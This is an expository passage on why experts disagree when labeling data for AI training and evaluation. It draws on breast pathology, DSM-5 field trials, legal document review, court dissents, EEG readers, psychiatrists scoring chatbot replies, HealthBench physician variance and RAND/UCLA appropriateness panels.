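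The developers had based much of the original standard for the two breast tools on biopsies, but the hospital tested the tools mainly against a radiologist's opinion, which is a weaker standard. When a tool and a radiologist disagreed about a mammogram, either could have been wrong, and the managers reported many errors by both.

The managers carried on with the bone age, brain tumor and chest tools but were unsure about the two breast tools. They knew that a proper test of a breast tool needs biopsies or at least a year of follow-up, and they didn't have enough of either. The brain tumor tool was easier to accept because there was no agreed standard for it to meet, and one manager thought the existing way of measuring brain tumors was so bad that almost anything would improve on it.

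### When the check is weak

A biopsy is a much better check on a mammogram than another radiologist's opinion, but its result is also an expert's judgment, made by a pathologist examining tissue under a microscope. In the largest test of pathologists' agreement on breast tissue, 115 pathologists from eight US states each independently read 60 slides from a set of 240. Three internationally recognized specialists had already set the reference standard. They read every slide independently and were unanimous on 75 percent, then met to settle the rest.

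The 115 pathologists matched the specialists on 75.3 percent of readings. Their agreement depended heavily on the diagnosis:

| Specialists' diagnosis | Pathologists who agreed | Gave a less serious diagnosis | Gave a more serious diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 4% | – |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Atypia (unusual cells that raise the risk of later cancer) | 48% | 35% | 17% |
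| Benign without atypia | 87% | – | 13% |

The overall figure probably makes everyday practice look worse than it is. AHRQ PSNet's *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, a summary of the study on a US patient-safety website, repeats the researchers' warning that they deliberately chose relatively difficult cases. Atypia made up 30 percent of the slides but only 4 to 10 percent of real biopsies. The pathologists also had only one slide per patient and could not order further tests or ask a colleague. The mix of cases doesn't explain the 48 percent figure for atypia, since that covers only atypia slides. Even the three specialists' first readings matched their final diagnosis on only 80 percent of those slides.

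For invasive cancer, it is reasonable to treat the label as a fact that nearly any competent pathologist would find. Atypia is harder to label because it lies on a continuum between normal and cancerous tissue, and pathologists don't always draw the line in the same place twice. According to *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, a report on a new imaging technique, pathologists who reread their own cases after six months repeated a diagnosis of atypia only 53 percent of the time.

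Later events don't easily settle who was right. Most women with atypia never develop breast cancer, so a healthy patient doesn't show that the diagnosis was wrong. Treatment also changes the outcome. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* describes ten disputed British biopsies that 13 experts read again. In all ten cases, surgeons had since removed more tissue, which contained no atypia or cancer, and the next mammogram was normal. These results couldn't show whether the first sample had contained atypia, because the first biopsy might have removed all of it.

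Seventeen of the 240 American slides are a good test of the claim that expert labels are ground truth. The three specialists at first disagreed about these slides, and the diagnosis they settled on differed from the one practicing pathologists gave most often. With about 29 pathologists reading each slide, a developer could reasonably have used either answer as the target. A model that learned the specialists' answers would get all seventeen right by the specialists' standard and all seventeen wrong by the pathologists'. The researchers say there is no evidence that the specialists' diagnoses predict patients' health any better than the other pathologists' do. Using the pathologists' most common diagnosis for these slides hardly changed the overall results, but the choice could matter a great deal to a patient whose slide resembles one of them.

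Psychiatry usually has an even weaker check, because no scan or blood test confirms most of its diagnoses. The American Psychiatric Association's manual, now in its fifth edition (DSM-5), defines them by the symptoms a patient must have. Before publishing it, the association ran trials at 11 academic centers in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions in their usual way, without knowing of any earlier diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports a kappa of 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia. The kappa for major depression, one of the most common psychiatric diagnoses, was 0.28.

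At the four centers that tested depression in adults, clinicians diagnosed it in about 30 percent of patients on average. At that rate, a kappa of 0.28 means that a second clinician would confirm only about half of the first clinician's diagnoses. A model trained on one clinician's diagnoses of depression would therefore learn from labels that another clinician would often reject.

In the trials, a kappa from 0.20 to 0.39 counted as "questionable" and one from 0.40 to 0.59 as "good", although Landis and Koch had called roughly the latter range only moderate. Results also varied widely between centers that used the same criteria. The kappa for depression ranged from 0.13 in San Antonio to 0.42 in Los Angeles. For mild neurocognitive disorder, it was 0.76 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.18 in Los Angeles. The kappa from one center can therefore be a poor guide to how reliable a diagnosis is elsewhere.

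Some of the disagreement came from patients who had several problems at once. One clinician might diagnose a veteran with post-traumatic stress, depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder, while another might decide that post-traumatic stress explained all the symptoms. They would agree about the stress disorder and disagree about the other three, even if they had heard the same story. Patients may also have told the two interviewers different things. The criteria for depression were the same as in the previous edition. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial on the trials, notes that a separate diagnosis of mixed anxiety and depression, proposed to deal with the overlap, had a kappa of zero.

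Better agreement would not by itself show that the manual had identified real illnesses. The field trials report gives the example of fever, which doctors can measure reliably although patients with fevers have many different diseases. Psychiatrists have some evidence about whether a category is real, such as whether patients with the same diagnosis respond to the same treatment, follow a similar course or have affected relatives. Over many years, that evidence can support or undermine a whole category, but it can rarely show which of two clinicians was right about a particular patient.

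### Lawyers reading the same documents

In American lawsuits and government investigations, companies have to hand over documents that are relevant to a request, and they pay teams of reviewers to mark each document as relevant or not. In *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010) had two new teams review 5,000 of the documents that 225 attorneys had reviewed when Verizon bought the telephone company MCI.

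The new teams agreed with each other on 70 percent of the documents, but most documents were irrelevant, and agreement about those raised the figure. Both teams marked only 28 percent of the documents that at least one of them marked as relevant. The overlap between either new team and the original attorneys was about 16 percent. The original attorneys had marked roughly one document in ten as relevant, while each new team marked about one in four. A model trained on the original review would have learned a much narrower idea of relevance than a model trained on either new team's review, and each model would have looked inaccurate when tested on the labels used to train the other.

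No later event shows whether a document was relevant. A judge can rule on a disputed document but sees very few of them, so in practice the lawyer in charge of the case decides. In the Verizon experiment, a senior company litigator ruled on the documents that had split the two teams. In *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, Grossman and Cormack (2012) examined disagreements from another large review and concluded that most were plain mistakes rather than legitimate differences of opinion, and that few of the documents were borderline.

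Lawyers who are more specialized also disagree. The European Court of Human Rights decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights, and researchers often train models to predict its decisions from the facts of a case. To check whether a model relies on sensible facts, they ask lawyers to mark the passages that support the outcome. *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2023) reports only weak agreement between two experts in international human rights law who did this. Much of the disagreement arose because the task left the legal context unclear. For example, whether a fact about prison conditions matters depends on what the prisoner is complaining about.

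The court's ruling settles whether there was a violation. The judges also give reasons, but they don't mark which sentences in the statement of facts counted. To judge the marked passages, researchers have only the experts' opinions and the instructions they gave the experts.

### Dissents, appeals and borders

Judges often disagree in public. Most cases that the Strasbourg court examines in detail go to a chamber of seven judges, who decide by majority, so a state can lose by four votes to three. If seven radiologists split four to three over whether an X-ray shows a fracture, at least three of them have made a mistake, and a later scan may show which. The three dissenting judges have not made that kind of mistake, because they agree with their colleagues about what the court decided. They disagree about what it should have decided, often because they give more weight to a different precedent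 or principle.

When judges' votes are turned into targets, the right target depends on the model's task. If the model has to state what the court decided, the target is "violation" and the three dissenting votes are irrelevant. If it has to estimate how a similar case would go, the split is useful because a four-to-three ruling suggests much less certainty about the next case than a unanimous one does. Xu and colleagues (2024) collected the Strasbourg judges' votes in *Through the Lens of Split Vote* and found that the confidence of models trained to predict outcomes matched the judges' disagreement only to a limited extent.

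A dissent can also become the law. In *Betts v. Brady* (1942), the US Supreme Court ruled six to three that states did not always have to provide a lawyer for a poor defendant accused of a serious crime. Justice Hugo Black dissented. The court unanimously overruled *Betts* in *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), and Black wrote the opinion. Deleting his 1942 view from a dataset as a labeling error would have removed the best available statement of the later rule. It would still have been wrong to tell a defendant in 1950 that Black's view was the law.

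Even a unanimous ruling can be overturned. In 2009, in *Lautsi v. Italy*, a seven-judge chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided unanimously that crucifixes in Italian state classrooms violated the Convention. At Italy's request, the case went to the court's Grand Chamber of 17 judges, which found no violation in 2011 by 15 votes to two. The chamber judges had perfect inter-rater agreement, yet a model trained on their ruling would now give the wrong answer. No new facts about the classrooms had emerged, and the second ruling replaced the first because the Grand Chamber has the authority to overrule a chamber.

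Such a ruling is closer to ground truth than an expert's atypia diagnosis, because the judges' decision itself determines the legal answer. But that answer holds only in the court's territory and only until a later decision or statute changes the law. Other legal experts don't have this power. If a panel of law professors unanimously rejected the *Lautsi* judgment, Italian schools would still be free to keep their crucifixes.

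The correct answer can depend on place as well as time. A will that someone writes by hand, dates and signs without witnesses is generally valid in France but generally invalid in England, where the law requires two witnesses. A French and an English lawyer asked whether the will is valid would disagree, and both would be right about their own law. A majority vote among lawyers from several countries would only reflect which countries the developer had recruited from. The sensible remedy is to state the jurisdiction and the date in the question, as LEXRUBRIC does in part by limiting itself to Chinese law. Naming the country isn't always enough, because US federal appeals courts sometimes interpret the same federal statute in opposite ways, and each interpretation binds the lower courts in its own region until the Supreme Court chooses between them.

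Most people who ask a lawyer for help have a problem on which no court has ruled. The lawyer must predict what a court would do, and a later judgment could show whether the prediction was right, just as weighing the ox tested the guesses about its weight. Such checks are rare because most disputes settle before judgment, and the ones that reach a judge are often unusually close. In most cases, a developer training a model on legal advice therefore has to rely on lawyers' predictions, with no ruling to compare them against.

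## Why experts disagree: mistakes, missing information, thresholds and schools of thought

When no ruling or later outcome can settle a disagreement between experts, a developer can still ask what caused it. Suppose someone tells a medical chatbot they have had a sore throat for two days and asks whether they need antibiotics. The chatbot advises waiting. One physician rates the reply good and another rates it bad.

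When two physicians disagree about whether to prescribe antibiotics, one of them may have made a mistake, such as overlooking the user's mention of a fever. They may also be missing information. If the user didn't give an age, one physician may have pictured an adult and the other a child, who would be more likely to have a bacterial infection. Or the physicians may have different thresholds. Both might put the chance of a bacterial infection at 20 percent, which is enough for one of them to prescribe but not for the other. They may also belong to different schools of thought. One might believe that doctors should hold back antibiotics to slow the spread of resistant bacteria, and the other that a doctor's duty is to the patient who is asking. The training data would contain the same two labels in all four cases.

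Philosophers and social scientists have drawn up similar lists. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues review one in which disagreement comes from experts' personal failings, gaps in their information, or their different ways of defining the problem. Another list adds verbal disagreement, in which experts use the same word for different things, as can easily happen when a rubric is vaguely worded.

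Disagreements in a single dataset often have several causes. Schaekermann and colleagues had three certified sleep technologists label 1,920 half-minute stretches of sleep recordings with one of five stages. The technologists disagreed on 29 percent, then met to discuss 30 of the disputed stretches. Sometimes a stretch contained two stages and the technologists disagreed about which one dominated. Sometimes their screens displayed the signal at different heights, so the same wave looked large to one technologist and small to another. In three cases, the label depended on how many times a technologist had gone through the recording, because later parts revealed the sleeper's habits.

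The technologists all agreed on an answer for each of the 30 stretches, although they could have declared any of them unresolvable. The answers they reached through discussion often differed from the original majority vote (kappa 0.54), and matched one technologist's original labels hardly more often than chance. That technologist may have made many mistakes or may have deferred to the other two.

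### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein sort disagreement by the form it takes in the data, whatever its cause. They define noise as unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. A score that a rater gives to a reply then has four parts:

score = the reply's average score + the rater's general leniency + the rater's particular reaction to this reply + variation on the day.

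Differences in general leniency are level noise, differences in particular reactions are pattern noise, and one rater's variation over time is occasion noise. If the parts are independent, their variances add up:

total noise = level noise + pattern noise + occasion noise.

A physician who scores half a point below colleagues on average adds level noise. If the same physician takes off a further point whenever a reply recommends a supplement, that is pattern noise. If the physician gives the same reply a 3 on Monday and a 4 on Friday, that is occasion noise. Separating pattern noise from occasion noise requires raters to judge the same item twice. When each physician sees each reply only once, an unusually low score could reflect a lasting opinion or the physician's mood that day.

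The form of the noise isn't enough to identify its cause. A mistake can be occasion noise if it comes from a slip of attention, or pattern noise if a physician has learned the wrong dose and repeats the error every time. A school of thought can make its members stricter about everything or only about certain replies. Differences in threshold usually appear as level noise and are the easiest cause to describe mathematically.

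### One estimate and two thresholds

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer's threshold model describes a physician who must decide whether to treat a patient without knowing whether the patient has the disease. *The threshold model revisited* sets out the calculation. If p is the probability of disease, the expected value of each choice is

treating: p × U₁ + (1 − p) × U₂

not treating: p × U₃ + (1 − p) × U₄.

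Each U is the value of one outcome: U₁ for a sick patient who gets treatment, U₂ for a healthy patient who gets it, U₃ for a sick patient who goes without, and U₄ for a healthy patient who goes without. The benefit of treatment is what a sick patient gains from it, U₁ − U₃. The harm is what a healthy patient loses by it, U₄ − U₂. The two choices have equal value when p × benefit = (1 − p) × harm, and solving for p gives

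threshold = harm / (harm + benefit).

The physician should treat when the probability of disease is above this threshold. *How do physicians decide to treat*, an empirical test of the model, gives the example of a sore throat that may be a streptococcal infection.

Suppose two physicians both put a patient's chance of infection at 20 percent. The first thinks the benefit of antibiotics to an infected patient is nine times the harm to an uninfected one, so that physician's threshold for prescribing is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. The second thinks the benefit is only three times the harm, which makes the threshold 25 percent. The first prescribes and the second doesn't, so they give opposite labels to a reply that advises waiting. Two physicians with the same threshold could also give opposite labels if one put the chance of infection at 8 percent and the other at 30 percent. Developers could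 tell these situations apart by asking for the probability as well as the verdict.

Two experts who make identical estimates will disagree on exactly the cases that fall between their thresholds. If 5 percent of ordinary questions fall between 10 and 25 percent risk, the two physicians will agree 95 percent of the time. If a developer deliberately collects difficult questions and 40 percent of them fall in that range, they will agree only 60 percent of the time.

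Thresholds vary widely between decisions. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that clinicians may treat for malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy. Psychiatrists make a similar calculation when deciding whether a chatbot should refer a user to a crisis line after a possible hint of suicide. Those who think an unnecessary referral does little harm will want one even at a low probability of suicide risk, while those who expect such referrals to drive users away will want stronger evidence.

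According to *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*, there is evidence that clinicians do not calculate this way when making decisions, and that the thresholds they state don't match the ones their decisions imply. Thresholds are still useful, according to the paper, for comparing physicians with one another, and studying disagreement requires only that comparison.

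### How far thresholds explain disagreement between EEG readers

Some of the best evidence about thresholds comes from neurologists who read electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity. People with epilepsy often have brief abnormal spikes between seizures, and neurologists have to tell these spikes from harmless waves that look similar.

In *Interrater Reliability of Experts in Identifying Interictal Epileptiform Discharges in Electroencephalograms* (Jing, Herlopian and colleagues, 2020), eight specially trained experts labeled 13,262 waveforms as epileptic spikes or not. Pairs of experts agreed on an average of 72.4 percent of the waveforms. Two of the eight tended to see more spikes than the group, and two saw fewer.

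The team suspected that the experts saw much the same thing in each waveform but required different amounts of evidence before calling it a spike. To test this, they measured 23 features of each waveform's shape, such as its height and the steepness of its slopes, and fitted one statistical model to all eight experts' labels. The model gave every waveform a probability of being a spike, and the team chose a separate cut-off for each expert. With these cut-offs, the shared model reproduced 73 to 88 percent of each expert's labels, with a median of 80 percent. The team also fitted a separate model to each expert's labels, in case one expert relied mostly on height and another on slope. These individual models were no more accurate than the shared one, to two decimal places.

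The result supports a shared standard with different thresholds, but it leaves a lot unexplained. A randomly chosen colleague's labels would match an expert's 72 percent of the time, and the model with a personal threshold improved on that by only about 8 points. The individual models also used the same shape measurements as the shared one. The experts had looked at ten seconds of recording from every electrode, and if some of them reacted differently to that context, neither kind of model could have detected it.

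*Interrater reliability of expert electroencephalographers*, a later study of a wider range of abnormal patterns, also concluded that experts varied mainly in their thresholds and much less in their expertise. Differences in thresholds accounted for a median of 75 percent of the variation in how experts traded precision (few false alarms) against sensitivity (few missed cases).

*Measuring expertise in identifying interictal epileptiform discharges* also describes an online test, built from the 13,262 waveforms, that estimates a reader's skill separately from the reader's threshold. It can distinguish someone who often mistakes harmless waves for spikes from someone who recognizes spikes well but is reluctant to label them. However, it scores readers against the original eight reviewers' labels, so a reader who saw something they had all missed would lose marks.

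If thresholds cause most of the disagreement, a written rule should reduce it by giving everyone the same threshold. Yuan, Katyal and colleagues (2025) tried this with nine EEG experts in *Utility of the IFCN criteria for identifying interictal epileptiform discharges by experts*. The experts first judged 200 recordings in their usual way. At least 30 days later, they judged the same recordings again, without being told they were repeats, and also marked which of six official criteria each waveform met. The official advice is to call a waveform epileptic if it meets at least four.

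Agreement hardly changed, going from 0.48 to 0.47 on a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. The experts became more reluctant to call spikes, but they remained about as far from the consensus as before. One reason may be that they all knew the criteria already. Another is that each criterion has its own threshold. For instance, one criterion requires the wave to differ in duration from the background activity, and the experts had to decide how much difference was enough. Their agreement was only fair on four of the six criteria and moderate on the other two.

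Other EEG studies had the same difficulty. In *Sensitivity and specificity of the Salzburg EEG criteria for nonconvulsive status epilepticus*, two raters used a written standard for detecting prolonged seizures without convulsions and disagreed on 107 of 469 recordings. A third of those disagreements were about whether slow brain waves met the criteria for being rhythmic. In *Interrater reliability of interictal EEG waveforms in Lennox–Gastaut Syndrome*, a study of a severe childhood epilepsy, three specialists labeled waveforms, and the most common mismatch was that one of them saw nothing worth labeling. The researchers took this as a sign that the specialists differed in how far a waveform could depart from the textbook pattern and still count.

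The experts in the written-criteria experiment were fairly consistent with themselves. Eight of the nine matched their own earlier labels with a kappa above 0.60, even though the instructions had changed. Most disagreement between experts on a familiar task like this seems to come from stable differences.

### What three psychiatrists disagreed about

EEG readers agree on what they are looking for, but Jafari and colleagues argue that the psychiatrists in their study disagreed about what makes a reply good because each followed a different clinical philosophy.

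The team wrote messages from imaginary users with conditions such as depression, psychosis and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The messages varied in symptom severity and in how openly the user described the symptoms. Four AI models answered 90 messages each. The psychiatrists practiced with the rubric for 90 minutes and discussed their differences on sample replies, then scored all 360 replies independently. Even so, their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation (ICC), was low, ranging from 0.087 for how clearly a reply set out the AI's limits to 0.295 for how well it showed that the AI had listened.

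The psychiatrists disagreed most on the most dangerous subjects. Their scores differed from their mean by an average of 0.60 points on replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, 0.57 on replies about self-harm and 0.46 on replies about ADHD. Seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm, and two more concerned psychosis. The gap between suicide and ADHD is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.26, so the order is more certain than the size of the gap. Different thresholds for directing a user to emergency help would explain this pattern well, but the psychiatrists did not separately record how likely they thought harm was in each case.

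Jafari and colleagues describe the direction of the two harm scales in two contradictory ways. Their rubric gives a 5 to a reply with "No foreseeable harm". Their discussion of the results treats a 5 as the most harmful score, and concludes that Psychiatrist C considered the replies both the most harmful and the least therapeutic. The psychiatrists had the rubric on their screens as they scored, so its direction is almost certainly the right one, and C in fact saw the least harm. The average scores then look like this, with 5 always the best:

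| Scale | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of possible harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Stating the AI's limits | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| All eight scales | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 |

C considered the replies safe but rather cold, and thought they said too little about being written by an AI. B found them the most harmful, so C was not simply a harsh marker.

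In interviews, the experts explained some of these differences. A said that the first question was always whether a reply could hurt someone, and accepted replies that avoided harm even if they did little to help. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure if it made the user give up. C stressed that a reply suited to one culture could be wrong for another.

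A and C disagreed most clearly on the scale for the AI's limits, where C gave nearly every reply a 2. C said a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A gave a 4.

Jafari and colleagues see this as a conflict of values, but the rubric may have caused part of the disagreement. It defines a score of 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", which combines two faults. A reply that has no disclaimer but stays within its role doesn't fit any of the five levels. C apparently scored such replies based on the missing disclaimer, while A scored them based on the sensible referral. If the rubric had separate items for disclaimers and overstepping, A and C might have agreed on both and differed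 only over how much a disclaimer matters.

Missing information probably contributed to the disagreement too. B said the psychiatrists had to imagine the person receiving each reply, and added, "But I might imagine a different person than you do." C pointed out that they didn't know how isolated a user was or whom the user might consult. Some of the apparent differences in philosophy might disappear if the messages described the users more fully.

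The interviews took place after the scoring, and the researchers searched them for explanations of patterns they had already found in the numbers. The interviews suggest what the psychiatrists had in mind, but they can't independently confirm it.

Each philosophy also has only one psychiatrist. A had four years of clinical experience and treated children and adolescents, B had 13 years and treated adults, and C had eight years and treated both. C's low scores for empathy could come from a cultural approach to psychiatry, from some other part of C's training, or from C's personality. To separate the effect of a school of thought from that of an individual, researchers would need several psychiatrists from each school and would have to show that members of the same school agree with each other more than with outsiders.

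Jafari and colleagues write that neither averaging nor adding raters can resolve the disagreement. More raters would not bring these three psychiatrists closer together, but they could show whether C's standard is common in the profession or peculiar to C. With only three raters, the study can't rule this out. The team also doubts that discussion would help, since it might produce conformity instead of independent judgment. The sleep technologists resolved every case they discussed, but nobody asked the psychiatrists to discuss the replies they disagreed on. Jafari and colleagues do describe their result as an existence proof and call for other panels to repeat it.

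Judges of emotional support can agree much better under other conditions. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) asked two raters from a university counseling program whether 60 chatbot replies showed particular behaviors, and how strongly. The raters' kappa was 0.80 for soothing the user and 0.69 for offering another way to see the situation, but 0.40 for endorsing the user's own view of events. The higher figures may be because the raters judged what a reply does, which is a narrower question than how good it is, or because both had come through the same program. The study can't show which explanation is right.

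### Where the variation lies in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas studied a much larger panel, the 186 physicians who made HealthBench's 60,896 judgments, and found little sign that individual physicians mattered. They counted a criterion marked "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, then divided the variation between three sources:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Which physician judged | 2.4% |
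| Which criterion applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The physician's share measures general leniency, or level noise. It is small but not trivial, because it implies a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points in how often physicians pass a reply. A physician one standard deviation more lenient than average would pass about 82 percent of replies, and one who is a standard deviation stricter than average would pass about 69 percent.

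Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8 percent to pattern noise and occasion noise. This overstates the noise, because their calculation has no term for differences between cases. If every physician agreed that one reply met a criterion and another didn't, that difference would also be counted in the remainder.

Their other figures allow a rough correction. When two physicians disagree, one records a 1 and the other a 0, a pair with a variance of 0.5. Physicians disagree on 22.5 percent of cases, so disagreement contributes about 0.225 × 0.5 = 0.11, or 62 percent of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting 2.4 points for leniency leaves about 60 percent for pattern and occasion noise together. The other 22 points of the remainder come from differences between replies on which the physicians agreed.

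Even after this correction, the physicians' reactions to particular cases account for about 25 times as much variation as their general leniency. Nobody knows how much of this case-specific variation is occasion noise, because no physician judged the same case twice.

The team looked for features that would predict disagreement among physicians and found few. Physicians didn't disagree noticeably less on questions that seemed to be in their own specialty, although the team had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they had judged. The wording of the criteria and the length of the replies predicted disagreement very little. Physicians tended to agree about clearly good and clearly bad replies and disagree about borderline ones, as the threshold model predicts. But the team measured a reply's quality by how many physicians had passed it, so part of this pattern is true by definition.

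Missing information was one of the few causes with a clear effect. In a separate exercise, physicians had sorted some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Borgohain and Mariathas compared how often physicians split over the replies:

| Kind of uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
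| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

When information was missing, the odds that physicians would disagree were 2.55 times as high, and the probability slightly more than doubled. Genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect (odds ratio 1.01), although the confidence interval of 0.82 to 1.25 is compatible with a modest one. These categories explain only about 3 percent of the variation in whether physicians disagree, so filling in the missing details would still leave most disagreements unexplained.

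Physicians agree as well on medically uncertain questions as on straightforward ones, probably because they were judging how a reply expressed uncertainty, not whether its medicine was right. The three groups have a combined disagreement rate of 19.2 percent, exactly the rate for HealthBench's group of criteria on such hedging, so the cases probably all come from that group. Two physicians who would treat a patient differently can easily agree that a reply admitted the evidence was unclear, but they might disagree sharply about which treatment it should recommend.

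### Why the psychiatrists and the physicians look so different

Schools of thought seem to be the main source of disagreement in the psychiatrist study and barely appear in HealthBench, but the two groups had different tasks. The HealthBench physicians applied criteria already chosen by consensus, so a physician who believed that every reply should mention that it came from an AI could not express this unless a criterion covered it. Choosing the criteria this way would therefore have removed much of the disagreement over what makes a good reply before grading began. The psychiatrists had to judge broad qualities such as empathy, so they could apply their own ideas of what those qualities meant.

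The 2.4 percent for physicians would also miss most schools of thought, because it measures only leniency averaged over all the criteria. Psychiatrists B and C, for example, were almost equally lenient overall, with C's scores averaging only 0.12 points below B's over the eight scales. But C's scores were 1.4 points lower on stating the AI's limits and 0.8 points higher on the severity of harm.

HealthBench contains a trace of the same thing. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for each physician being strict on some criteria and lenient on others, these differences accounted for roughly 8 percent of all the variation, more than three times the share for general leniency. That 8 percent was over half of what they had attributed to the criteria. The differences could reflect schools of thought, personal habits or different readings of the same words.

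Jafari and colleagues picked their psychiatrists for their differences, which would add to the contrast between the two studies. The studies are compatible if physicians seldom differ much in overall strictness but do differ in what they are strict about. Both suggest that experts disagree more when they have to guess who is asking.

### Answers without a settled opinion behind them

An expert may sometimes have no opinion for the label to record, although all of these explanations assume there is one. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when a survey repeated a political question months later. They seemed to be answering out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey researchers now call such answers non-attitudes.

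In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two public collections of ratings that researchers use to study human feedback on AI. The raters were not specialist panels. One rater saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a friendly greeting on three occasions and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral reply about whether a celebrity was a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues call the second case a constructed preference, meaning one formed on the spot. The rater may have seen the reply as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

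Wording also affected the scores. In an extreme case, one rater scored the harmfulness of two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems as 100 and 0, although the requests differed only in phrasing. When raters judged pairs of requests with the same meaning, 71 percent of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other and 17 percent were more than 30 points apart.

The team selected 44 cases in which the same person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and classified 57 percent of them as non-attitudes. Because the sample included only inconsistent ratings, this figure doesn't mean that most ratings are non-attitudes.

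In the data on harmful requests, unstable ratings did not cancel out. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests. The new verdicts were not necessarily better, because filtering for consistency can favor people who see harm everywhere. A rater who gives every request 100, for example, is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better model.

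Specialists probably have firmer opinions than these raters on questions they deal with every day, as the EEG readers' consistency suggests. They may be less consistent on questions new to their profession, such as how often a chatbot should remind a suicidal user that it is not a therapist. Psychiatrist C's long run of 2s looks like a settled view. For most of the other scores in that study, we can't tell whether the view was settled, because each psychiatrist rated each reply only once.

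## When a consensus belongs to one panel

Experts can agree for different reasons, and the training data look the same whichever reason applies. For example, nine psychiatrists may give a chatbot's reply the same score because almost any psychiatrist would, or because the project's trainer told all nine how to score replies of that kind.

A consensus is panel-specific when one panel agrees on an answer that an equally qualified second panel, or later outcomes, would not confirm. The second panel must come from the same pool of experts and work independently of the first. Outcomes are a less exact check because they can show that a panel was wrong, but not whether other panels would have made the same mistake.

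If 60 percent of qualified experts would approve a reply, a majority of nine experts picked at random will approve it 73 percent of the time, and two such panels will reach the same verdict only 61 percent of the time. If 90 percent would approve it, two panels will almost always agree. Panels are therefore most likely to disagree on questions that closely divide the profession, and discussion can hide that division. When five members persuade the other four, the panel becomes unanimous, but a second panel is no more likely to reach the same verdict than before.

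A panel-specific answer can be correct. If a panel happens to include several of the few doctors who have read an important new trial, its verdict may be both unusual and right. A bias shared by a whole profession is not panel-specific, because a second panel would repeat it. For example, any panel of radiologists using the standard scale for knee X-rays would have missed the same sources of pain. Legitimate local practice, such as the French and English rules on handwritten wills, is consistent within its own area but differs from practice elsewhere.

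| | Second panel from the same place | Panel from elsewhere | Later outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel-specific consensus | Often differs | Often differs | May favor either panel |
| Bias shared by the profession | Agrees | Usually agrees | Contradict both panels |
| Legitimate local practice | Agrees | Differs | Support each panel in its own setting |

### Three panels drawn from one list

The best direct evidence comes from surgery. In the mid-1980s the research institute RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed a method for judging whether doctors perform a procedure too often or too rarely. Clinical trials seldom cover a patient's exact combination of symptoms and test results, so the method fills the gaps with expert opinion.

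*The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes how a panel judges when a medical procedure is appropriate. Researchers review the evidence and write a list of hundreds or even thousands of clinical scenarios. One describes a patient with severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment, disease in two heart vessels, and low to moderate surgical risk. Panel members, typically nine, rate the procedure for each scenario from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). They first do this alone at home. Then they meet for a day or two, see how their ratings compare with the others', discuss the differences and rate every scenario again. A median of 1 to 3 makes the procedure inappropriate and a median of 7 to 9 makes it appropriate, unless the ratings are too far apart. Some panels also rate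 whether a procedure is necessary, meaning that doctors must offer it.

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse of Medical Procedures*, ran the whole process three times in parallel for each of two procedures, hysterectomy and coronary revascularization (restoring blood flow to the heart). Specialty societies nominated experts, and the researchers drew three panels of nine from the list by stratified random sampling, so each panel had a similar mix of specialties. The panels worked separately on the same scenarios.

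| Question | Agreement between panels | Three-way kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is coronary revascularization inappropriate? | 94–96% | 0.52 |
| Is coronary revascularization necessary? | 92–93% | 0.83 |
| Is hysterectomy inappropriate? | 70–88% | 0.51 |

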